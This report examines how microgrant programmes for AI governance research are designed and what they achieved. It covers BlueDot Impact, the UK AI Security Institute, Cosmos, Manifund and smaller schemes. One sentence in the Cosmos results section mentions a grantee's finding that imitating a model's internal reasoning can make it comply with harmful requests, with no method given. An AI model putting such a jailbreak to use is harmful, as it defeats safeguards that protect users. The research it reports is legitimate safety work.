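# Microgrant programmes for AI governance research: how they are designed and what they have achieved

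## What a microgrant is and what its designer has to decide

A microgrant is a small grant, usually no more than about $20,000, that a funder gives to one person or one short project after a short application and with light reporting. Community foundations, arts bodies and universities have long made such grants. In the 2020s several funders began to use them for work on artificial intelligence (AI). Some of that money goes to AI governance research, which studies the laws, institutions, company practices and international arrangements that steer how developers build AI and how people use it. For example, a lawyer might compare how two countries make companies report AI accidents, or a sociologist might interview hospital managers about how they buy diagnostic software.

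AI governance research seldom needs a laboratory, but it takes weeks of free time and often some data, a round of interviews, a train fare or paid access to the AI models under study. A university lecturer's salary and departmental budget can usually cover these, while a recent graduate or a civil servant between jobs has neither. For them, $500 might cover a trip to interview officials in Brussels, and $5,000 might cover a month or two of writing. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, offers *Rapid Grants* of up to $20,000 for living costs, research access, computing power, conference travel and fieldwork. On Manifund, a website where people post projects for donors to fund, an organiser asked for $5,000 to bring 16 academics and policy specialists to New Zealand's first AI safety conference, a little over $300 each.

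Free time is the hardest of these to judge, because the funder cannot know what will come of it. In April 2022 Caleb Withers, a former policy adviser to the New Zealand government, received $15,000 to explore several ways of reducing the risks of AI, including cybersecurity and studying China's attitude to AI. According to the grant record, *Caleb Withers*, he later became a research assistant at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, where he worked on two AI safety projects and wrote reports and opinion pieces on AI policy.

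### Small and fast are different things

A fast grant is a grant of any size that the funder decides on within days or weeks. Many microgrants are fast because funders have less reason to deliberate when little money is at stake, but large grants can be fast too. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe, mostly offered grants of between $100,000 and $2 million. Applicants with a project in mind could fill in the first form in under an hour. The foundation expected to reply within four weeks and to decide within eight.

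The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, called its 2024 awards "fast grants", though they could be more than ten times the usual microgrant ceiling. The scheme was for research on "systemic" safety, meaning the protection of hospitals, banks, power grids and other parts of society as they take up AI. Ministers announced the £8.5 million at an international summit in Seoul on 22 May 2024 (UK government, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*). The institute's guidance, *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), published the same day, promised around 20 exploratory awards. The trade outlet Computing quoted the institute as saying that applying "should be fast and easy" (*UK announces £8.5m grant 'to push boundaries of AI safety research'*).

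Applications opened on 15 October, the same day the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* set the maximum grant at £200,000 per project. Most of the later dates below come from the timetable in the UK AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants*.

| Date | Step | Weeks since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2024 | Ministers announce the scheme | 0 |
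| 15 October 2024 | Applications open | 21 |
| 26 November 2024 | Applications close | 27 |
| Mid-December 2024 | Results of the first sift due | 30 |
| Mid-January 2025 | Final decision due | 34 |
| 5 February 2025 | Planned start of the grants | 37 |
| 9 May 2025 | A university reports two of the awards | 50 |

AISI allowed about seven weeks, including Christmas, between the application deadline and the final decision. That is quick for public research funding and just about fits the definition of a fast grant. But an applicant who heard about the programme in May had to wait 21 weeks to apply and 37 weeks for the planned start. By October, AISI had dropped "fast" from the programme's title.

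It may also have run late. The UK AI Security Institute's undated announcement of the winners, *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, uses a name that the institute adopted only on 14 February 2025, according to a note on its *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*. So the public probably learned of the awards after the planned start. The awards were public by 9 May 2025, when King's College London described two of them in *King's scientists receive government funding to enable smooth transition*.

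Selection took much of the time. The UK AI Security Institute received over 300 applications, and more than 150 outside reviewers cut them to 82. An expert panel then assessed those, and the institute picked 20, an acceptance rate below 7 per cent. That much effort seems reasonable with £200,000 at stake in each case, but it would be far out of proportion for a grant of $2,000.

### The choices

The designer should set the maximum grant first, because it limits how much it makes sense to spend on every later step. With a low maximum, a funder can back many people without investigating any of them for long. But some good projects will not fit, and an applicant may get a quarter of their budget and have no way to raise the rest. BlueDot responded by varying the scrutiny with the size of the request. When it raised its limit to $10,000, it warned in *We've given out $50,000 in Rapid Grants*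 that a request above $5,000 might lead to a short call.

The designer also has to decide who may apply. An open call can reach people the funder doesn't know, and AISI said it wanted to reach "groups we have little awareness of or so far underestimated", but staff then have many applications from strangers to assess. In 2024, BlueDot Impact instead limited its *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects* to people then taking or teaching its courses, and aimed to answer within two working days. A funder that already knows its applicants can decide quickly, but its money goes to people who are already involved.

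AISI's call was also less open than it looked. In May 2024, the institute wanted applicants "associated with" a host organisation. By October, the UK AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a set of answers to common questions, allowed only employees of an eligible organisation to lead projects. This excluded independent researchers, who have the fewest other places to apply.

Funders who collect applications in rounds can compare them side by side and choose the best, but people whose conference or public consultation falls between two rounds can't get money in time. With rolling applications, applicants can get money when they need it, but reviewers have to judge each proposal against a mental standard, and the budget may run out before late applicants apply. Astralis set a closing date but assessed applications as they arrived, and advised people to apply early.

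The designer also has to decide who selects the grants. One person can do it in an afternoon and can back an idea that a committee would find odd, but that person's blind spots and friendships then affect the whole portfolio. Panels and outside reviewers should catch more mistakes, and a funder can defend their decisions in public, though they take longer and probably lean towards proposals that nobody dislikes. AISI used both, made the final decision itself, and reserved the right to choose part of its shortlist at random. This resembles a partial lottery, in which reviewers set a quality bar and the funder chooses at random among the applications that clear it.

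Payment in advance lets someone without savings start work, but the funder may lose its money if the work never appears. With reimbursement, the funder sees receipts before it pays, but the grantee has to find the cash first, which may rule out a student or a researcher in a poorer country. BlueDot's 2024 scheme reimbursed its grantees. The Challenge Fund, a later UK AI Security Institute programme, offers academic institutions and non-profits grants of £50,000 to £200,000. It normally pays at the end of a project, after the institute has approved a final evaluation report, though the institute will consider part payments along the way. A university can cover a year's costs on those terms, but hardly any individual could.

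Finally, the designer has to decide how much reporting to require. A grantee who only has to write two paragraphs at the end can spend nearly all their time on the project, but the funder learns little about which grants succeeded, and outsiders learn even less. AISI required its grantees to present work in progress at regular meetings and kept programme officers in frequent contact with them, partly to find research directions worth a larger grant later. On a $1,000 grant, two or three such meetings could take up much of the time the grant pays for.

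### Funding a dud and refusing a good project

A funder can make a mistake by funding a project that produces nothing or by rejecting one that would have produced something valuable. Smaller grants reduce the cost of the first mistake. Apart from staff time, a failed $5,000 project costs a fortieth as much as a failed $200,000 one. But if a rejected applicant gives up on a good project, the dataset or policy brief never gets made, and that loss is the same whether the applicant asked for $5,000 or $50,000.

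When a grant costs less, a project needs a lower chance of success to be worth funding. Let *p* be the chance that a project succeeds, *V* its value to the funder if it does, and *c* the full cost of the grant, including administration. The project is worth funding when *pV* > *c*, or equivalently when *p* > *c/V*. Suppose success would be worth $50,000. At a cost of $25,000, the project needs a better than even chance, but at $5,000 it needs only a chance of more than one in ten. A funder that requires even odds for $5,000 grants will therefore reject many applicants it should support.

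This reasoning has limits. Less expensive projects tend to be less valuable, since $500 does not pay for a large survey. Some projects can also do harm, for example by giving a ministry bad advice, and a small grant can lead to serious harm. Funders see which of their projects failed, and donors may ask about them, but funders don't see what rejected applicants would have done unless they follow up with them. Rejecting a good project, which is the more important mistake in small grants, is therefore harder to notice than funding a bad one.

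### What the grant changed

Even a project that succeeds may owe little to the grant. Additionality, the part of a result that would not have happened without the money, is hard to measure. Withers, for example, had worked in government and had recently completed a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown University when he applied, so he might well have reached a Washington think tank anyway. The $15,000 may have got him there a year sooner, or turned him towards AI when he would otherwise have worked on something else. A list of what he did afterwards is not enough to tell whether the grant made a difference.

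Funders try to judge in advance what difference a grant would make by asking applicants. The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund seeks research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", a yes-or-no test that any applicant can claim to pass. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*, which support moves into full-time AI safety or biosecurity work, use a softer test. Applicants must explain what the grant would change, such as an earlier start, full-time work or a more ambitious plan, but need not show that the move would be impossible without it. The softer test seems better, because small grants more often speed up or expand work than cause it to happen at all.

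Additionality matters even more to funders who practise hits-based giving, which means funding many risky projects in the expectation that a few large successes will outweigh the failures. A hypothetical funder makes twenty grants of $5,000, or $100,000 in all. Sixteen produce nothing of value. Three produce solid papers that the funder values at $10,000 each, and one leads a parliament to fix a flawed clause in an AI bill, which the funder values at $300,000. The total value is $330,000, more than three times the amount spent.

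Now suppose that the three papers depended entirely on the grants, but that the person who worked on the bill had savings and would very probably have done the work anyway. If there was a one in five chance that the grant made the difference, the funder can credit itself with $60,000 for the bill and $30,000 for the papers, which is less than it spent. If the chance was one in four, the credit for the bill rises to $75,000 and the programme comes out slightly ahead. Nobody can estimate such a chance that precisely. A hits-based programme can therefore publish an impressive list of successes without showing whether it was worth running, because the answer depends on one or two cases.

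### Two small schemes from 2022

In November 2022, when money for AI safety work had become scarcer, Chris Leong, Damola Morenikeji and David Kristoffersson announced one of the smallest schemes in the field, which they funded themselves. Their *AI Safety Microgrant Round* (2022) offered $6,000 in total, with a maximum of $2,000 per grant. The application form took less than 15 minutes. Shortlisted applicants would have a call within two weeks of the deadline, and the organisers hoped to confirm grants within about a week of the call. They were aiming at requests so small that a larger fund, EA Funds, might have too much overhead to handle them well.

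They limited the round mainly to field-building, which means drawing people into a field through courses, fellowships and local groups. They did so because they expected most technical projects to be much harder to evaluate. One of their examples was a $2,000 grant to hire two facilitators for an introductory course, and it is easy to judge whether that is enough money. An AI governance research proposal is harder to judge from a 15-minute form, because its value depends on whether the argument will prove sound and whether anyone in power will read it. A funder that keeps its costs down by choosing projects that are easy to judge may fund very little research.

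The organisers also acknowledged that small grants often make little difference to what would have happened anyway (low additionality). They therefore wanted to supply at least a quarter of a project's budget or make a qualitative difference to it, and were unenthusiastic about putting $2,000 towards a project that still lacked another $8,000. Their best counter-example was a $200 payment by one of them towards ten mathematics lessons, the results of which the student used to win a further grant.

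The round's results are unknown. The organisers named no grantees in the announcement or in the discussion beneath it. A reader who later asked whether the scheme was still going was told that it had been a one-time event, and that two other organisations, Nonlinear and Lightcone, had since run their own grant rounds.

The University of Oxford's humanities centre, TORCH, advertised a very different scheme in the same year, with money from the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity. The launch notice, *Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance launched*, called the awards "experimental grants". The later call, *AI Governance Fund*, had four tiers: up to £500 for projects of at most six months, mainly for students; up to £3,000 for a year; up to £10,000 for two years; and up to £25,000 for longer work. All but the top tier fall within the usual size of a microgrant. The fund took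 a broad view of governance, welcoming book clubs, plays and exhibitions as well as legal and policy strategies against the power of technology companies.

A committee reviewed the applications and promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline, 6 May 2022. The grants were small and reasonably fast, but getting one was not simple. Applicants needed an Oxford account and approval from their department or faculty, typically about a week before the deadline, and undergraduates also needed a statement of support from a tutor. The university published a single set of criteria for all four tiers, so on paper a student who wanted £500 had to meet the same tests as a team that wanted £25,000. The criteria covered fit with the fund's themes, specific audiences, lasting legacy, and a realistic timetable and budget.

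The results of the University of Oxford's *Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance* are as hard to trace as those of the *AI Safety Microgrant Round*. The university evidently made some awards, because it linked to examples of recent ones in its 2022 call. But the fund's own page named no projects and had only a notice that they would be announced shortly.

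## BlueDot's Rapid Grants and Cosmos Grants

The organisers of the two 2022 schemes left little record of what their grantees did. BlueDot Impact and the Cosmos Institute, an American non-profit, have published more about theirs. Most grants from both funders are for about $10,000 or less. BlueDot grantees send in a short report at the end, while Cosmos expects its grantees to finish, within 90 days, something that other people can use or read.

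### From application to report

An applicant for a Rapid Grant describes a plan and a budget on a form that takes about 15 minutes. Staff look for a worthwhile direction, evidence that the applicant can make progress, and a clear role for the money. BlueDot Impact decides in five days on average. Successful applicants then submit a claim through an online portal, and BlueDot runs any checks it needs and pays the whole grant as one lump sum. Grantees need written approval before they change their plans significantly. They must send a short completion report within 60 days of finishing the work or reaching the end of the grant period.

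Some of the restrictions matter more for governance than for technical work. Grantees can't spend the money on party-political donations or campaigning, so someone could probably use a grant to compare parties' AI policies but not to promote one of them. BlueDot also can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including China and India, whose AI policies are obvious subjects for research.

BlueDot Impact started much more cautiously, with a reimbursement scheme in 2024. BlueDot expected most grants to be between £50 and £1,000, and anyone who turned out not to need the money made no claim. The scheme covered expenses such as paywalled articles, software, modest travel and recruiting people for experiments, but not usually the grantee's own time. A later version kept these rules but gave BlueDot five working days to reply instead of two.

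In early 2026, BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* offered participants in a technical course $50 to $100 for a first experiment and up to $500 once they had promising results, with a separate application for each grant. Paying in stages works well when the first experiment costs $80 and takes a weekend. A governance project is harder to split up, because half of an interview study rarely shows whether the whole study will be good.

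| Period | Who could apply | Size | Payment | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | People taking or teaching a BlueDot course | Mostly £50 to £1,000 | Reimbursement | A claim for money spent |
| Early 2026 | Current and past participants in the technical project course | $50 to $100, then up to $500 | Reimbursement | A claim for money spent |
| April 2026 | Course participants, alumni, facilitators and active community members | Up to $10,000 | In advance by default | A short update |
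| Late November 2026 | Anyone, though people in the community have a better chance | Up to $20,000 | One lump sum after a claim and checks | A completion report within 60 days |

Under its early rules, BlueDot reimbursed only spending it had approved, so it didn't need much of a report. But a claim for a train ticket showed only that the grantee had travelled, and BlueDot could learn little from it about the interviews the trip was for. When it began paying in advance, BlueDot needed another way to find out what had happened. In April, according to a copy of its terms, it required "no formal report", only an account of what the grantee did and what came of it. BlueDot introduced the 60-day deadline later.

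The rule about time probably mattered most for governance research, which requires free time more than computing power. BlueDot would pay for computing power from the beginning, but as late as April 2026 it did not usually cover living costs, though applicants could argue for an exception. By November, time and living costs were first on its list of things to fund.

BlueDot Impact also changed what it looked for in applications. In April, it wanted "concrete work in progress" and a specific cost that was holding the work up, and it said its bar had stayed the same or risen. By November, people could apply for time to explore a direction or begin something new. This makes it easier for a lawyer or civil servant who is new to the field and has nothing to show yet to qualify, but harder for a reviewer to tell a promising applicant from one who merely writes well.

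### Forty grants a week

BlueDot's totals grew quickly after it raised the limit. The April figures in the table below come from BlueDot Impact and from *BlueDot Impact Rapid Grants 2026* (2026), a guide published eight days later by Opportunities for Youth, a website that lists funding for young people.

| Date | Grants so far | Total so far | Average grant | Average since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
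| 14 April 2026 | 77 | Just over $50,000 | About $650 | |
| 22 April 2026 | 88 | Just over $91,000 | About $1,030 | About $3,700 |
| Late November 2026 | 1,362 | $4.3 million | About $3,160 | About $3,300 |

The average grant seems to have jumped as soon as BlueDot raised the limit, and it then stayed at roughly that level even though BlueDot doubled the limit again. However, eleven grants in eight days is a small sample, and BlueDot may not have updated its count every day. The average is now less than a sixth of the maximum, so most applicants evidently ask for, or get, much less than they could.

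The early average of $650 combines a few large grants with many small ones. In April BlueDot named six people and groups who had received between $1,000 and $8,000 each, for a total of $26,000, about half of all the money granted to that point. The other 71 grants averaged about $340. This fits BlueDot's description of its typical grant as a few hundred dollars for computing power or credits to use commercial AI models.

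BlueDot made about 1,285 grants between mid-April and late November, or about 40 a week. The UK AI Security Institute allowed about seven weeks to choose 20. BlueDot hasn't published how many applications it receives, but its staff would read about 80 a week if it funds half of them, or 160 if it funds a quarter. At 20 minutes each, 160 applications would take 53 hours, more than one person's full-time job. Staff would also receive about 40 completion reports a week if every grantee sends one.

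At that pace reviewers can't investigate many applicants, so they probably rely on signs that are quick to check. One such sign is taking part in a BlueDot course, since a facilitator has already seen the applicant prepare and argue for several weeks. According to BlueDot Impact's *Grants*, people can now apply without having taken a course, but BlueDot tells applicants that course participants, alumni, facilitators and active members of the AI safety or biosecurity community are more likely to succeed.

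Rapid Grants account for 92 per cent of the grants BlueDot has made under its four current programmes and 36 per cent of the money. BlueDot has also made 84 Career Transition Grants, which average about $63,000. Much of its income has come from one large donor. Good Ventures, a foundation, records that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $25.6 million over three years for BlueDot's general support. BlueDot can spend general support as it chooses, so it is unclear how much went to Rapid Grants.

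### How much went to governance

BlueDot publishes a list of grantees, but its totals don't separate AI governance from technical AI safety or biosecurity. The best evidence on the split is its description of the first 77 grants. Most paid for computing power and model credits, mainly for technical research by people on its courses. If these were 39 grants of $300 each, they totalled about $12,000. The six larger grants totalled $26,000. None paid for governance research, though one supported meetups that dealt partly with policy. That leaves perhaps $12,000 for everything else, so governance research probably received less than a quarter of the money, and possibly far less.

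This estimate covers only the first $50,000, about 1 per cent of what BlueDot has now given out. BlueDot gave out the rest after widening the programme, and the share for governance may well have risen once applicants could ask for living costs. The estimate is therefore too narrow to show that the programme as a whole is technical.

Four early grants had some connection with governance:

- **A reading group on AI governance.** BlueDot has not given the amount. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Club* advertises online sessions in which people read and discuss a paper, for example one on a framework for giving several groups a say in how language models are governed. In April about 120 people a week attended this and two similar groups, on testing AI models and on cybersecurity, and BlueDot hoped to reach 300.
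- **Meetups in New York.** Sally Gao received $1,000 to run events on AI safety. Her guests included Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who sponsored the state's RAISE Act on the safety of advanced AI.
- **A tracker of AI regulation.** Opportunities for Youth lists an open-source platform of this kind among the projects BlueDot had funded, but doesn't name the grantee or the amount.
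- **A tracker of how communities respond to data centres.** This comes from the same list, again with no name or amount.

The reading group and the meetups may have helped people learn about policy and meet a legislator. Neither was meant to produce research, and BlueDot has not reported any from them. The two trackers would count as outputs, since other people could inspect and use them. A good regulation tracker might save a small ministry weeks of work. But without the grantees' names, nobody can check whether the trackers are accurate, current or used.

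Technical participants' work is better documented. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists about a dozen project write-ups from early 2026, all of them technical. One participant, Ivan Wiryadi, tested whether a tool that detects high-stakes chatbot conversations still worked after he translated the test data into Indonesian, and found that it lost only about 1 per cent of its accuracy. These write-ups come largely from a course in which everyone had to finish a technical project in five weeks, so they are little evidence of the balance between technical and governance grants. They do show that BlueDot can publish short accounts of small projects, and similar accounts of the governance grants would be very useful.

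### What BlueDot means by "worked"

In April 2026 BlueDot wrote that its small grants programme had "worked" and gave this as its reason for expanding it. As evidence, it cited the 77 small grants it had made quickly and with little paperwork, and its view that some of the larger ones were among its "highest-impact bets".

The most detailed example is a $4,800 grant to AI Safety Poland to organise meetups across the country. According to BlueDot Impact, hundreds of people attended, and dozens of people the group referred went on to take a BlueDot course. If "dozens" means at least 24, BlueDot paid no more than $200 for each new participant. That seems cheap if most of them would not have found the course otherwise.

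The other examples are harder to assess. Aaron Maiwald received $5,000 to attend a biosecurity conference in Washington and meet senior people in San Francisco. Zac Saber received $8,000 to leave a start-up programme and test an idea for an AI safety company. Eitán Sprejer received $4,200 to pay people to teach BlueDot's technical project course in Buenos Aires. BlueDot had made its grants only in "the past few months", so it was judging these more on their promise than on their results.

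BlueDot's stated mission is to build a workforce for AI safety, so it is reasonable to judge its grants by whether they bring people into the field. By that measure, an active national group in Poland is a success even if no member ever writes a policy brief. Such a success doesn't show that the grants are a good way to fund governance research, and BlueDot didn't claim that they are.

It is also unclear how much difference the grants made. BlueDot wrote that it had sometimes approached people and suggested they apply for money for work they were already doing. This is a good way to find capable people who would never have applied on their own. But a grant probably adds little when the work is already under way, unless the person was about to stop or could do much more with the money.

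BlueDot has not published an acceptance rate, a breakdown by subject, the share of grantees who finished their projects, or the number who went on to one of its larger grants. It also has not compared grantees with similar people it rejected. No post on the BlueDot Impact blog from May to mid-November 2026 has a title that suggests a review of the results. The completion reports should contain most of the material for such a review. Staff would need perhaps a week to pick 100 grants at random and publish a line or two on what became of each, including the failures.

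### Cosmos Grants and the truth-seeking track

The Cosmos Institute supports "philosopher-builders", its term for technologists who bring philosophy into their engineering. Its grants are inspired by Emergent Ventures, a fast-grant programme run by the economist Tyler Cowen, who is also a founding fellow of the institute.

In summer 2026, Cosmos Institute offered grants of $1,000 to $10,000, and sometimes more, with a decision in about four weeks (*Cosmos Grants are back!*). Anyone could apply, with or without credentials, and most applicants were individuals. Cosmos assessed applications as they arrived during a round that ran from late June to 26 July, whereas BlueDot takes applications all year.

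Cosmos runs one track on human autonomy and another on truth-seeking. The autonomy track is for projects that help people keep using their own judgement when an AI system could decide for them. Cosmos runs the truth-seeking track with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group. FIRE (2025) announced the track's launch on 16 May 2025 and promised $1 million in cash and computing credits for open-source projects, with decisions in about three weeks and 90 days to build a working prototype. The company Prime Intellect provided the computing credits.

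FIRE gave three examples of what applicants might build: an AI system that challenges the user's assumptions, an arena where AI models debate and a crowd scores them, and a tamper-proof public record of AI answers. Projects similar to all three later won grants. Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* lists a debating tournament for AI models with human judges, and an AI "thought partner" that questions the user. In 2026 Cosmos funded two public ledgers, one to track how AI models treat lawful but contested speech and the other how their answers change over time. Some of these applicants may have had the idea already, but a good many seem to choose their projects from the funder's examples, so funders should choose those examples carefully.

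Cosmos chose the 27 projects in its first truth-seeking cohort from "hundreds of applications". If there were at least 200, the acceptance rate was below 14 per cent. At the usual maximum of $10,000 each, the projects would have used $270,000 of the $1 million pool. Cosmos Institute's *Announcing the Second Cohort of Cosmos Grants* reports 25 grantees in an earlier general round. After the July 2026 deadline, Cosmos Institute announced a much bigger cohort of 80 projects, with 40 in the autonomy track, 33 in the truth-seeking track and seven from a seminar at the University of Oxford.

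### What Cosmos grantees produced

Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Grants* describes the results of six past projects, which are more concrete than anything BlueDot has published about its own small grants. Brandon Duderstadt built a language model that tracks how word meanings change over time, and the ACL 2026 conference accepted the resulting paper. Caitlin Morris developed a way to assess the social side of learning and published research at two conferences. Another grantee showed that imitating a model's internal reasoning can make it comply with harmful requests, then won an OpenAI contest for finding such weaknesses and had a paper accepted at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

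Other grantees started organisations. Cheng-Wei Hu founded Wondering, a learning app based on a tool that turns text into diagrams. Paul de Font-Reaulx co-founded Sophron Research, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Cosmos Institute says his grant work inspired the organisation.

This is a respectable list for grants of this size, but it is a selection of successes. Cosmos had made at least 52 grants in the two earlier cohorts, and it hasn't said how many of those grantees produced a deliverable. The grants also matter more in some of the six cases than in others. Morris's research formed part of her doctorate at the MIT Media Lab, so she might well have done much of it without Cosmos. Kasey Klimes built a tool for learning through projects and then started a company with a different focus. The developer of a tool for adjusting the hidden choices in AI answers went on to a Cosmos fellowship,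 which shows only that Cosmos itself valued the work.

None of the six projects is about governance. On a generous count, six of the 80 projects in the 2026 cohort deal with lawmaking, public decisions or the rules that AI companies set for their users. The second cohort had three such projects out of 25. Two of the older governance projects have had plenty of time to produce something.

Seth Lazar, a political philosopher at the Australian National University, received a grant in the second cohort for an AI governance project. He planned to develop technology and regulation for an open market in AI agents, so that a few platform companies would not control the programs that act on people's behalf. Cosmos later named Lazar as a member of its network of academics but has not included his project among its published results.

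Caleb Maresca, a doctoral student who works on AI and economic systems, joined the first truth-seeking cohort with Policy Explorer, an AI tool for analysing the effects of policies and the assumptions behind them. Such a tool could help an official see, for example, that a forecast of job losses depends on one doubtful estimate. Maresca's 90 days ended long ago, but Cosmos does not mention Policy Explorer among its six featured projects or in the results it gave when it announced the 2026 cohort. He may still have finished it. Funders tend to feature the projects that make the best demonstrations, and could choose a popular app over a policy tool with a dozen serious users in government.

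It is too early to judge the 2026 governance projects. Andrea Álvarez Marín in Costa Rica is building an index to test whether legislators who use AI keep their independent judgement. John Peter Quigley in New York State is building a nonpartisan assistant for legislative work that cites public records. If Cosmos took four weeks to decide on applications that arrived at the deadline, those grantees' 90 days would have ended in late November at the earliest.

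### A completion report or a 90-day deliverable

Outsiders can learn more from a deliverable than from a completion report. They can run a prototype or read a paper and judge it themselves, whereas a completion report usually goes only to the funder, and its writer has a strong incentive to make the project sound successful. A fixed deadline also helps people who tend to let projects drift. The evidence so far for Cosmos's grants includes papers and working software, while for BlueDot's it is mainly events and attendance.

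Requiring something that works within 90 days affects which projects people propose. The requirement suits an index, a ledger or a piece of software much better than a study of how courts should assign blame for an AI agent's mistakes, because the study's product is an argument that may take a year to get right. The second Cosmos cohort included essays, podcast episodes, a survey and a framework for measuring how AI concentrates power. In 2026, Cosmos wanted ideas that a grantee could turn into a practical demonstration or prototype, and most of its governance projects were tools, tests or games. The deadline also makes it hard to do research that depends on officials, since a researcher could easily spend the first 60 days arranging interviews with ten regulators.

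Over three months, a $10,000 grant comes to about $3,300 a month and a $1,000 grant to about $330. Few people can live on that in London or New York, where many of the grantees are based, so most presumably have a salary, a scholarship or savings. The cohorts include many professors, doctoral students and company founders. BlueDot's higher limit and its willingness to pay living costs make its grants more practical for someone without other income or savings.

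BlueDot's light reporting is easier to defend for its smallest grants. A page on what happened is about all a funder can reasonably ask for $340 of computing power, especially as the applicant has already spent time on the form. For a $15,000 grant, a page seems too little. BlueDot requires much more from people with its Career Transition Grants, which start at $20,000. They must send weekly updates, attend regular check-ins and write a final report, while someone with a $19,000 Rapid Grant only has to write a completion report. A sensible compromise would be to require a public output for any research grant above about $5,000, such as a short paper, a dataset or a frank note on why the project failed. Grantees could choose the form and agree the date with BlueDot at the start.

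### How each funder's outlook shapes its choices

BlueDot Impact wants to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and biological threats. It says its AI governance course focuses on the most capable models, and on what governments and others should do as these models approach and pass human ability. The course does not cover compliance with the European Union's AI Act or algorithmic bias in hiring tools. The grants have their own criteria, but BlueDot favours people from its courses, so the same priorities probably apply.

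Cosmos is more worried that people will let AI do their thinking for them, or that a few companies or officials will control what AI systems may say. It presents its grants as funding for projects that may fall outside the dominant approaches in AI safety. FIRE took a more pointed position in its announcement, contrasting freedom with "censorship or control" and listing "liability fears" among the things that could lead AI systems to suppress speech. The truth-seeking track would therefore probably be a poor fit for a proposal to make AI companies liable for more of the harm their models do, though it might interest BlueDot. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt's ledger of how models handle contested speech is a much more obvious choice for FIRE than for BlueDot.

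The two outlooks overlap. Keir Reid, another member of the second Cosmos cohort, set out to measure and reduce the risk that AI concentrates power in a few hands. Cosmos could fund this as a defence of decentralisation, and BlueDot could fund much the same proposal as work on a catastrophic risk. But an applicant would be wise to present it to Cosmos as a working measurement tool built within 90 days, and to BlueDot as a few months of research that might lead to a career in the field.

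## Manifund: letting individual experts give the money

Unlike BlueDot and Cosmos, which choose their own grantees, Manifund leaves much of the choosing to outsiders. It gives each of these "regrantors" a budget and lets them decide alone which projects to fund. For example, an organiser used Manifund's website to seek $5,000 for New Zealand's first AI safety conference. *Where regrantors give*, Manifund's public index of regrants, lists two grants to the conference in May 2026, of about $2,000 and $3,000, from Ryan Kidd, a regrantor who runs MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

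### From a budget to a bank transfer

A donor pays money to Manifund's charity and either names the regrantors or lets Manifund name them. A regrantor looks for projects among people they know or the proposals on the site. When they find one they like, they choose the amount and explain their reasons in a public note beneath the proposal, typically including their reservations, how they chose the amount and any conflicts of interest. Manifund's staff check that the grant is genuine, legal and within the charity's mission, and then send the money. At the launch in 2023, Manifund expected the process to take less than two weeks after a first conversation. Manifund (2025) reported that, when speed was needed, money reached the grantee's bank account less than a week after the regrantor's recommendation.

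Manifund's staff don't have to agree that a project is good, so nobody else is responsible for catching a regrantor's mistakes. When Manifund launched the programme, a grant-maker who had worked on a committee commented that he made his best decisions in a team. Austin Chen of Manifund replied that teamwork also has drawbacks, and that for grants below perhaps $20,000 he would lean towards moving faster. That seems about right, and $20,000 is also the usual ceiling for a microgrant.

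Regrantors mostly keep their day jobs, many of them at AI companies and safety organisations. Manifund would ideally like at least five hours a month from each, and in 2023 it didn't pay them. They can't take the grant money themselves. Becker, one of the most active regrantors, has a public page showing a balance of about $99,000 that he can grant but not withdraw. Manifund's main argument for the system is that any professional grant-maker knows a limited number of people and subjects. It expects many newcomers' first $100,000 of grants to be better than a professional's last $100,000.

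### How much of it goes in microgrants

The plans for 2026 in this table come from an appeal to donors by Manifund (2026).

| Programme | Regrantors | Starting budget for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 launch | 14 | $50,000 to $400,000 | About $2 million planned |
| April 2025 to June 2026 | 13 | $100,000 or more | $2.0 million given |
| 2026, smaller plan | 10 to 15 | $100,000 | $2 million sought |
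| 2026, larger plan | About 35 | $200,000 for 15 people, $50,000 for 20 | $5 million sought |

Between 2023 and mid-2026, the programme made 331 grants to 201 projects, totalling $5.1 million and averaging about $15,000 each. Manifund describes regrants as small grants of $5,000 to $50,000, but those above $20,000 are too big to be microgrants. In the cycle that began in April 2025, 125 of the 146 grants were for about $20,000 or less, and they averaged roughly $6,500. The other 21 took about 60 per cent of the money, so a donor to the programme will mostly fund grants larger than microgrants.

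Small grants to one project can also add up. AI Digest, which makes interactive explainers about AI, received seven grants totalling $97,000 from four regrantors in that cycle. Six of the seven were within the microgrant range.

Judging by their titles, six of the 146 grants paid for work on AI governance or policy. They total about $33,000, less than 2 per cent of the money, and include $12,000 to start an AI governance exchange focused on China and $5,000 for a project on precautionary governance of very advanced AI. Forethought, which researches how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, received another $365,000. If its work counts as governance, the share rises to about a fifth.

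Kidd made four of the six small governance grants, so their number depended heavily on his interest in the subject. Manifund acknowledges that its past regrants leaned towards technical work, and its *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026) names five people from policy and advocacy whom Manifund would like to add.

### Leo Gao's ten grants

Leo Gao, an AI alignment researcher, set up an even simpler scheme. He messaged Chen for help with the logistics of "microgranting", sent a document for review and launched the programme the same day. By July 2026 he had made ten grants of $10,000 each, mainly for technical safety work, according to Manifund's *Find funding, fast*. He takes applications all year and asks for ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate to support. He says he is tired of the language of academic grant applications.

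Manifund handles the payments. It describes the scheme as a pilot for regrantors who fund part of their budgets themselves, so at least some of the money is presumably Gao's. A donor who spends their own money can accept a failure rate that a foundation would struggle to explain to its board. The fixed sum also saves time because nobody has to debate how much each project needs.

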